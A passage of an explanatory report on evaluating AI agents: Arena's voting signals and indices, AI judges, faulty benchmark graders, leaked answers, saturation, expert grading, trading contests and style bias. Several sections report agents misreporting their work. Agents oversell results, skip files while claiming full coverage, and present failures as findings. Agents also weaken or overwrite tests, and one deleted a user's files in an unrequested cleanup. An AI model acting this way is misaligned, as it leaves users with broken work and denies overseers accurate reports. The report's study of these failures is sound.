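Bash recovery had the same flaw, because it covered only sessions in which a command had failed. It also treated any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even if the agent had moved on to something else. The simple rules that detected failures counted empty searches and tests that had worked correctly as errors, and they missed errors inside chains of commands. On 12 October Arena renamed the signal Bash Reliability and changed it to the number of failures per command, so a session without failures now counts in a model's favour. An AI judge now decides from each command's purpose and result whether the agent caused an error. Many models' scores shifted as a result of these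 changes.

On 18 November Arena replaced the ranking with the Agent Arena Index, with the aim of Arena's announcement being clearer scores and more useful benchmarks. The index gives equal weight to four signals: Task Completion (the new name for confirmed success), Praise vs. Complaint, Steerability and Bash Reliability. Tool hallucination is no longer among them. In June Arena had said that it would retire signals as they lost relevance, which is a plausible fate for a signal about nonexistent tools once most models have stopped calling them. (The FAQ on Arena's help page still described Steerability and Bash Reliability in the old way on the day of the change.)

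Three of the four remaining signals depend on the user's approval, so approval now makes up 75% of the overall score, up from 60%. The fixes made the signals fairer to careful models but gave users no more information. If the repair shop's owner approves her site on Friday and discovers the double bookings on Monday, the index still records a completed task.

### Failures in the record of a session

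Arena's Alignment Index is an attempt to count some of what users miss. Arena defines three kinds of failure:

- *Unauthorised action*: the agent goes beyond the user's request or permissions, for instance by deleting the old price list.
- *False attribution*: it attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts, such as a claim that the owner asked for the deletion.
- *Deceptive completion*: it claims to have finished a task that it hasn't finished.

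GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored near the top, and Arena found that newer generations did better than older ones. Arena defines the failures on its help page but does not say who or what labels them. With 90,000 sessions to label, Arena is much more likely to have used an AI judge, like the one behind Bash Reliability, than human readers. The index can be only as accurate as the labeller's decisions about which actions were unauthorised.

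*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) shows more clearly how such labelling can work. Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions. About 5,000 came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work. The team looked for "overselling", where an agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is, and "monitor evasion", where it weakens tests or reviews without permission.

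For each behaviour, the team gave a description and some annotated sessions to Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, which drafted detailed rules. People then reviewed the rules and rewrote them where necessary. An AI judge applied them to every session, marking whether the behaviour occurred, whether the decision was close and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be blatant and persistent, show malicious intent or have serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse.

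The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%, compared with 0.1% and 0.0% in Transluce's own sessions. One agent, while converting a set of tests to a new format, deleted one that it couldn't get to work. It mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning but presented the conversion as complete, with a green tick, in its closing summary, so a user who read only the summary would have had no reason to complain.

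Zhang warns against using these figures to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of jobs. Arena's index avoids this problem through random assignment.

Rates are much higher in tests designed to tempt agents into cutting corners. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents in five scenarios, then compared each final report with a record of the files the agent had opened. The agent skipped some files in two thirds of the runs. In about four out of five of those runs, or more than half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

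The skipped files mattered because the researchers had planted defects in the material, and runs with a misleading report missed them almost twice as often as runs in which the agent touched every file. Letting the agent delegate to helper agents increased the number of files covered but did not fix the misleading reports. Differences in what the studies counted help explain the gap between this rate and Zhang's 1.8%. Zhang counted only severe cases, in whatever work users brought, while NolanSmyth and colleagues counted any undisclosed gap in a long and tedious job.

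Broken tools can also lead an agent to conceal a failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) presents 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or mismatched sources of information, and tests 11 models on them. It looks for "upward deception", in which an agent conceals its failure and takes actions that nobody requested, without reporting them. The term comes from a comparison with an employee who lies to a superior to look good or avoid punishment.

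An agent can cause hidden damage without deceiving the user. In eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish describes an agent that completed his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not asked for. A helper agent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish had backups. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI attributed most such cases to an "honest mistake" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home directory, and mistakenly deleted the home directory. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access without the usual protections.

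A voter who judged Kudish's task blind when the result appeared would have chosen the agent that was about to delete his files. Arena users now face the same risk because, according to Arena, they have been able to connect Agent Mode to their email, calendars and online files since October 2026.

### AI judges in place of voters

An AI judge is faster than a crowd, and it can read the whole record of every session, taking a few minutes for each. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model an immediate rating on real tasks while human votes accumulate. Arena describes these ratings as calibrated, so they are meant to approximate the score that voters will eventually give. They save time, but if they predict votes accurately, they also fail to reflect problems that voters don't notice.

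AI judges are also biased. In September 2026, Arena reported that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those same responses. At that rate, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the model itself would choose it in 68%. On Arena's rating scale, this would turn a 70-point deficit against an opponent into a lead of about 130 points.

When a model prefers its own answer and human voters don't, the model may be recognising its own style, or the answer may be correct and the voters failed to notice. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) separates these explanations by using questions with objectively correct answers. Stronger models favoured themselves more, but much of that preference was justified because their answers were better. They also gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer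 it to a correct answer. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful self-preference.

A model that builds a booking site and wrongly concludes that it has prevented double bookings will probably make the same mistake when it reviews the site. A platform can stop a model from judging its own work, but a different model may make the same error, and then its review adds little. The judge needs outside evidence, such as the result of trying to book one slot twice.

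Arena tested a way of getting such evidence in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, published in November 2026. The judge is a computer-using agent that tries the finished application before rating it. Arena found that this improved both the ratings and the applications that models produced with their help. The new judge raised performance from 55.4% to 75.5% when used for inference-time scaling, in which a system spends extra computation on a request, for example by building several versions and keeping the best. Arena also trained a model with rewards based only on the judge's interaction with its applications, and the model gained 50 Arena points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gain of that size is enough to win about 57% of votes against a previously equal opponent.

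A judge of this kind could try to book the same slot twice on every site it rates, which hardly any voter would do. It would still have to come up with that test, and clicking through the site would not reveal that the agent had deleted the old price list. To detect the deletion, the judge also needs the files and the record of the agent's commands.

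## Votes and open competitions compared with fixed benchmarks

The main advantage of a fixed benchmark is that a script can catch errors most voters miss, such as double bookings and deleted files. But people who write scripts also make mistakes, and developers can learn the answers. Some organisations therefore pay experts to grade agents' work by hand. Others let agents compete on a result that needs no judge, such as trading profit.

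| | Fixed benchmark | Blind vote | Expert grading | Live contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task? | the test's author | each user | the author, often from real paid work | the organiser |
| Is there a correct answer? | yes, if the author got it right | no | no, but graders compare with a professional's work or a list of requirements | yes, the final balance |
| Can it leak into training? | yes | hardly, since users bring new requests | the tasks can | no, because nobody knows the outcome yet |
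| When does it saturate? | when agents pass nearly every task | when voters can't tell the leaders apart | when agents reach the professional standard | never |
| What does it cost? | writing the tasks, then computing | little per vote, but thousands of votes per comparison | computing, plus paid hours for every new agent | little, apart from prizes and losses |
| Can others repeat it? | yes | no | partly, since graders differ | no |
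| What does cheating take? | the answers, or access to the grader | many false votes | work that only looks finished | many entries, or very large bets |

### Faulty graders

In a sound benchmark, only an agent with the right skill can complete a task, and the grader passes only completed tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had unsound tasks, seven had unsound graders, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

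One of them, τ-bench, tests customer service, and 38% of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks only that the booking database hasn't changed, so an agent that returns empty replies scores 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scores 35%. One check in the repair shop's benchmark has the same weakness, because an agent that builds nothing leaves the price list intact, but the other checks would catch this failure.

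Zhu and colleagues measured how far such faults distort scores:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | serve customers | doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | program new features | agents can overwrite the tests | up to 100% with no task done |
| KernelBench | write code for graphics chips | tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | 31 points too high |
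| WebArena | use websites | the grader accepts irrelevant text and some empty replies | up to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | operate a computer | 13 of 46 tasks broke when websites changed | 28 points too low |

SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace the files inside without the password, so that each test only checked that 1 equals 1. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software bugs, the tests missed so many special cases that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong. Zhu and colleagues also used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill, which lowered its inflated scores by 33 points. One of its graders had accepted a "sleep" command in the database log as proof of a successful attack, although an agent could put the command there without the database running it.

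Answer keys written by experts can be just as unreliable. FrontierMath, published by the research group Epoch AI, is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. When Epoch AI had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human checks, the total was 42% of the original 350 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

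The first estimate was probably so low because a reviewer can easily miss a slip in a solution that takes days to reconstruct. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems, so a disagreement between a model and the answer key was a useful warning that the key might be wrong. The same check can be used on benchmarks for agents, but only once agents are good enough to be right where the key is wrong.

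### Leaked answers

Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, and published test questions end up in it. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues that many models already score highly on fixed tests through memorisation. An agent may also find the answers during the test. KernelBench, for example, left correct results in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent's code could read them.

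Keeping questions secret helps, but someone has to pay for them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for most of it. Epoch AI withholds the other solutions, which makes it possible to check for signs of a leak. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 it didn't.

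Training on the answers should have raised scores on the problems OpenAI had, but on Tier 4 scores were lower on those problems than on the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is only mild evidence against a leak, because with so few problems only a large effect would be detectable.

Votes are less exposed to leaks, since users bring their own requests, but developers can still learn what voters tend to like.

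### Saturation

A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath's Tier 4 went from nearly impossible to nearly finished in 14 months:

| Date | Best model | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | about 5–6% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
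| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives the first figure as 6.3%, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the October record. ProPakistani reported the June score, and Latent Space reported the September score. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so a model that scores 97.6% has solved 40 of them, and a better model can solve only one more.

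The June 2026 corrections account for some of the rise, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. They raised scores across the board, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. But they can't explain the earlier jump from 13% to 38%.

Agent benchmarks saturate too. Digital Applied (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led SWE-bench Verified in June 2026 with a score of 95.0%. Because the benchmark has 500 tasks, the 95% margin of error on that score is about 2 points. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct repair. The 5 points between the top score and a perfect one are therefore no larger than the known grading error.

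Authors can respond with harder questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove them in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Since no solutions were known, none could leak, and no one had to write an answer key. Each model gets a budget of $300 per problem, or $20,400 for the whole set. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. This design suits mathematics because a computer can check a new proof. It doesn't work for booking sites, where someone must first decide what makes a site good.

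### Repeating and inspecting a test

Much of the evidence against fixed benchmarks exists because outsiders could rerun them. Zhu and colleagues, for example, could submit an agent that does nothing and check its score. Nobody can rerun a vote this way, because the original users are no longer available and would not react the same way twice. Arena can recalculate its scores from old votes, as it did when it changed its formula, but it can't have the voters go back and check for double bookings.

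Storing models' answers also lets a benchmark's maintainers correct grading errors later. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its grader had mishandled one Tier 4 problem and re-graded models' answers from earlier runs, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. After the larger correction in June, it tested older models on the new version. Their scores rose but the ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist, because errors in the answer key had lowered most models' scores by about the same number of points. The errors therefore misled people choosing between models much less than people using FrontierMath to judge how good AI was at mathematics.

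Repeating a test requires the same settings as well as the same questions, so a score published without its harness is hard to reproduce. The Decoder reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on the same science test depending on the configuration, and that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points.

Many benchmarks don't publish enough for anyone to check them. Epoch AI began to review other groups' benchmarks in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Of eight that it assessed later that month, it graded one "Verified" and three "Flawed" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The other four provided too little information for a verdict. Epoch AI's own tests can fail too, since GPT-6 Astra found a way to break its board-game benchmark.

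### Experts as graders

An expert can open the files, look for hidden faults and recognise good work that doesn't match an answer key. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects, including 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans and web applications. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good.

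When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. In the same announcement, it reported about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, although that model had solved 40 of the 41 hardest FrontierMath problems.

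Better models explain only part of the rise, because the harness improved too. For the July results, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent played a demanding client and sent the work back until it approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. At the higher limit, testing one model on all 240 projects can cost $36,000 in computing, excluding evaluation.

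That expense makes an automated judge tempting, so the Center for AI Safety built one. It was an agent that opened both deliverables in the proper programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The developers tuned it until its overall pass rate on four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. On two newer models it passed far too much:

| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
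|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it could miss problems like the one in GPT-5.5's floor-plan project, where GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which requires much the same computer skills as the job itself.

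Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used expert grading to test agents on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results by the standards for human employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a manager would reject or send back the work on every one of those tasks.

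A quick reader would have missed some of the faults. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

The November round compared newer versions. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored roughly the same on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, but Fable led by 17 points on the hand-graded work, 82% to 65%. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the employee standard. Models with similar benchmark scores can evidently differ in ways that matter to an employer. But the size of Fable's lead is uncertain. The October round had only 11 tasks, so one task can move an average by as much as 9 points. The standard also comes from a single organisation, and another might weigh the same faults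 differently.

### Trading contests

Trading contests don't use graders. The organiser gives every agent the same starting sum, and the market determines the result. Nof1 and Recall see this as an answer to the complaints about fixed tests, because no agent can memorise future prices.

In the first season of Nof1's Alpha Arena, which ended on 3 November 2025, six models received $10,000 each, the same instructions and the same harness. They saw only numerical data. According to Ross, in *Zero alpha*, they could trade six crypto assets and decided every three minutes whether to buy, sell or hold. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

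| Model | Final balance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Nof1 then ran four two-week contests in which eight models traded US technology stocks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of the money overall. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in a contest where the models knew how their rivals were doing. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions.

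Recall used different rules for AlphaWave, its first competition. Over seven days, each agent recorded its intended trades and its reasoning on Recall's blockchain. The trades were simulated, so entrants risked no money. Recall ranked the agents by profit or loss and offered $25,000 in prizes. According to Recall's *Competitions*, it has since closed AlphaWave and announced a second week-long simulated contest, for agents that trade on Ethereum or Solana.

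Recall calls an agent that wins under live market conditions "a strong contender for real-world deployment". The more luck affects the results of a week of trading, the less those results show about skill, and the effect of luck can be calculated.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

The usual measure of trading skill is the Sharpe ratio. It is a trader's average yearly return, minus the return on a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the yearly returns. Call the average *m* and the standard deviation *s*. Over *T* years, the measured average has a standard error of *s*/√*T*. The t-value, which gives the distance of a result from zero in standard errors, is then expected to be

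t = m / (s/√T) = (m/s) × √T = annual Sharpe ratio × √T.

Researchers usually want a t-value of at least 2 before they rule out luck. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2, which is excellent, still needs a year to reach that t-value. A trader with a ratio of 1 needs four years.

| Length of contest | Expected t-value at a Sharpe ratio of 2 | Chance that this trader does worse than a safe investment |
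|---|---|---|
| 7 days (AlphaWave) | 0.28 | 39% |
| 14 days (Alpha Arena) | 0.39 | 35% |
| 3 months | 1.0 | 16% |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 2% |

The last column assumes that returns follow a normal distribution. Checking the balance every three minutes instead of once a day doesn't help, because the formula depends only on the total time.

Suppose this excellent trader competes against one with no skill, and both take the same risks. The better trader has a 58% chance of being ahead after a week. The contest is about as informative as a single vote from a user who picks the better booking site 58% of the time. A voting platform can collect thousands of such votes in a week, but the contest produces only one result for each pair of traders.

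Luck matters more in large contests, because the organiser looks only at the winner. Among 1,000 entrants without any skill, the luckiest will land about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If weekly returns have a standard deviation of 11%, that winner is up by about 35%. An entrant with a Sharpe ratio of 2 gains about 3% in an average week at the same level of risk. Against 999 unskilled entrants, it wins about one weekly contest in 420. Even after a full year, its chance of being first is about 12%.

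The winner among 1,000 entrants should have a t-value of about 3.9, instead of 2, to rule out luck. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2 would need nearly four years to reach that.

Entrants can also raise their chances by taking more risk. In a contest among 100 unskilled traders, one who makes bets twice as large as everyone else's wins about 11% of the time instead of 1%. Under AlphaWave's rules, the only penalty for a large loss was a lower place in the ranking. Entering many agents that make different bets also works, since only one of them has to be lucky.

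Qwen's victory in the first Alpha Arena season is consistent with luck. Its balance was 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the six competitors, and the luckiest of six equally skilled traders should be about 1.3 above. Qwen also came first in a live currency-trading test at the University of Hong Kong, gaining 9.9%, while DeepSeek, the Alpha Arena runner-up, lost 15.1%, the university reported. Two first places are slightly stronger evidence of skill than one, but the markets differed and both results cover short periods.

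The evidence that models typically lose money is stronger than the evidence for their rankings. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 trading arenas and found, according to ThinkAdvisor, that every arena had at least one profitable model but the median model made money in only two. A profitable winner is unremarkable, because if each of eight models independently had about a 19% chance of a profit, as in Nof1's later contests, at least one would make money in 81% of contests. The typical model's losses are harder to explain by chance. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, attributes them to models trading too often, at the wrong times and in the wrong amounts.

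Testing agents on ten years of past prices would not solve this problem, because a model trained in 2026 already knows what happened to the markets in March 2020, so its results would be worthless. The same leak affects fixed benchmarks. To avoid it, the organiser has to wait for new prices.

Recall acknowledges that developers may tune agents to a contest's scoring and that results are hard to reproduce. It recommends entering agents in several competitions over time. By the formula above, the excellent trader would need about 52 weekly contests.

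Scoring many separate forecasts is faster than scoring one balance. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, asks ten models to predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates, and ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. If a guess would be right half the time and the outcomes are independent, 100 forecasts at that accuracy give a t-value of 3.6. That is stronger evidence than the excellent trader could expect after three years.

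The best trading agents may also be missing from public leaderboards. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects anyone with a working strategy to keep it quiet and trade on it, because that earns more than publicity would. The top of a public leaderboard would then show only the best of the agents whose owners had no more profitable use for them.

### Do votes and benchmarks agree?

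Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, let 21 models trade for 50 days and found that a high score on Arena, which is based on votes, did not imply better returns. The result would look much the same even if voters rewarded the right things. If the models' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 1, skill would account for only about 12% of the variation in results over 50 days, and luck for the rest. Even a perfect ranking of trading skill would then have a correlation of only about 0.35 with the returns, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 21 models.

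The same caution applies to the Hong Kong test, whose results did not fully match the university's earlier ranking of models by reasoning ability.

Many leaderboards measured GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, which allows a less noisy comparison. Improvado found the two models level on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Epoch AI's index favoured Astra. Arena's agent ranking, which relies largely on users' reactions, put Fable first, though within the margin of error. At first sight, users disagreed with Epoch AI's index and preferred Fable where Artificial Analysis's index showed the models level.

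However, the benchmarks also disagreed with each other. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's index by subject. Astra led Fable 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable led 167 to 164 in software engineering. People bring agents a lot of programming and few research problems in mathematics, so a ranking built from their sessions should look more like the software index. For these two models, the choice of tasks explains the disagreement between user rankings and benchmarks at least as well as any difference between human judgement and automatic grading. The owner of the repair shop would learn more from a ranking that covers websites, whether it is based on user sessions or benchmarks, than from an overall score.

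## Popularity bias

Popularity bias is the part of a ranking that comes from appeal, familiarity or earlier success instead of the quality that readers want to know about. It can distort even a ranking that covers exactly the right work, such as small business websites. The term covers four problems, and a blind vote prevents only some of them:

| What affects the vote | Example | Does a blind vote prevent it? |
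|---|---|---|
| Manner | users prefer the agent with the longer, friendlier report | no |
| A familiar name | users favour a company they already know | mostly, unless the name leaks |
| Earlier votes | users pick the agent that is already ahead | yes, if they can't see how others voted |
| The make-up of the crowd | programmers vote, but shop owners buy | no |

### Style control

Suppose two agents build equally good booking sites. One reports in a single line that the site is ready, and the other sends a page with headings, bold text and a list of features. If the longer report wins more votes, part of that agent's score comes from presentation.

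Arena tries to remove this bonus with style control. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the method adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry fit, for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The predicted chance of a win becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)).

Here a and b are the two models' scores on a natural logarithmic scale, where one unit equals about 174 rating points. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each g is that feature's weight. The computer fits the weights and the scores together.

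For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 20 and 40 text tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, but answers of 500 and 520 differ by only 0.02. LMSYS then rescales the values to make the weights comparable. In 2024 it found these weights:

| Terms in the fit | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
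| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. One extra unit of length raises a model's chance of beating an equally strong model from 50% to 56%, or 43 rating points. For comparison, Google's two leading models were 11 points apart in November 2026. Lists seem to have a larger effect when the fit leaves out length, probably because long answers tend to contain more of them.

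When the fit included all four terms, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The correction can also penalise useful length. Users may prefer a longer answer because it explains its reasoning and the reasoning is good, but the fit can't distinguish this from a preference for length itself. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and proposes randomised trials as a solution. The effect of style also differs between products. In August 2025 Arena left its web search leaderboard on the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit while it studied which features of style matter there.

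Style control corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added controls for the number of emojis and for tone, which an AI model rated on a five-step scale. Very positive answers won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones, equivalent to a 100-point lead. Some of that lead may be deserved, since a cheerful tone is more fitting when the model has solved the problem. None of these controls would correct for votes that a booking site won because of its pretty calendar.

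### Llama 4

In April 2025, a model that Meta had tuned for voters reached second place on Arena, then called LMArena. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as a free download on 5 April. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an LMArena score of 1,417, but that score came from an "experimental chat version", not the downloadable model.

Testers soon reported that Maverick performed much worse elsewhere. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The version's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also added the downloadable version to the board, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April.

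In a statement of 8 April, quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference", and it promised to update its policies. LMSYS (2024) had already limited the leaderboard to publicly available models. But no rule specifically forbade testing customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets. He blamed the uneven quality on services still adjusting their Llama 4 installations.

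Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, still far above the version that Meta released. Differences in tone may explain part of the remaining gap, because the experimental version also lost places under sentiment control. The two versions may also have differed in ability. The drop of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference, since many models had nearly the same score. The Decoder noted that an older model, Qwen 2.5, ranked above the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

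The current rules are stricter. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score listed before a model's official release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can be retested. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores from anonymous pre-release tests as preliminary until the public model has enough new votes.

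The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message. A system prompt can change the tone and length of every answer. The current version no longer mentions this option, but a developer that trains a model to please voters still complies with all the rules if it releases that same model.

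### Popular answers and correct answers

Style control treats presentation as a warning sign that an answer may be hiding errors. In July 2026, Arena introduced a factuality ranking that looks for the errors themselves. As Arena describes it, the method has five steps:

1. Arena draws a random sample of battles.
2. It extracts the claims in each answer that a web search could settle. The age of the US president qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job does not.
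3. A group of AI search agents estimates the probability that each claim is true.
4. Arena averages these probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins on factuality, and a larger gap counts as a clearer win.
5. A combined Bradley-Terry fit gives a weight of 25% to these results and 75% to users' votes.

The 25% weight on factuality is large enough to change the order of the top models. When two models are close, the fit roughly takes a weighted average of their leads on votes and factuality, so a model 10 points ahead on votes ranks lower if it is more than 30 points behind on factuality.

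Arena has checked over 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles. The average answer contained five claims, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were equally likely in every claim and independent of each other, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in bad answers. Some of the errors are also trivial, since Arena calls its checking "very pedantic" (*How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026).

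Voter preference and factuality were only weakly related across models. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality rose. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply.

The more popular models were on average slightly more accurate, so this doesn't mean that models become popular by being inaccurate. But the correlation was weak, and when two measures are weakly correlated, the leaders on one are usually closer to average on the other. If the correlation were 0.2, for example, a model two standard deviations above average in popularity would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in factuality. Mixing in factuality would therefore lower the scores of most leaders even if none had sacrificed accuracy to please voters. The result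 does show that a high place in the voting ranking is only weak evidence that a model's claims are true.

The factuality ranking is an optional setting on the text and search boards. It misses an important kind of false claim, one that no web page can confirm or refute, such as an agent's report that it ran all the tests and they passed. Arena's help page gives nearly the same example of what the ranking leaves out.

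### Pleasing users as part of quality

One reply to these criticisms is that pleasing users is part of quality. Arena argues that rewarding style is not wrong, because a chat model has to communicate well. The reply is clearly right on some matters. For example, no expert can correct the owner of the repair shop if she prefers one calendar's colours.

Suppose a business owner asks two agents how long she may keep her customers' phone numbers. One gives a warm, detailed answer but gets the period wrong, while the other gives the right period in one dry sentence. She doesn't know the law, so she votes for the answer she enjoys reading. Such cases may be fairly common, since Arena found that models were least factual on legal and government questions.

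A user's approval is good evidence of an agent's quality only where she can judge the result. A useful test is whether she would keep her vote after learning what she couldn't see when she cast it. She would still like the colours an agent chose for her calendar, but she would take back a vote for legal advice once she learned the advice was wrong.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested this kind of judgement with deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Readers can see at a glance that an answer is short, but they need knowledge or research to find a factual error.

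But correcting votes for factual accuracy alone would go too far. Arena argues on its help page that people would prefer a very short, entirely true answer to a detailed one that is 90% true only when the stakes are extremely high. The owner might reasonably keep her vote for the detailed answer after learning about its errors, if they concerned minor points.

### Names and positions

Blind voting prevents users from favouring a familiar name only if the name stays hidden. Some users ask the models who they are. In July 2025 Arena strengthened a filter that finds these conversations and drops their votes, which make up less than 4% of the total. The filter can't catch users who recognise a model by its style.

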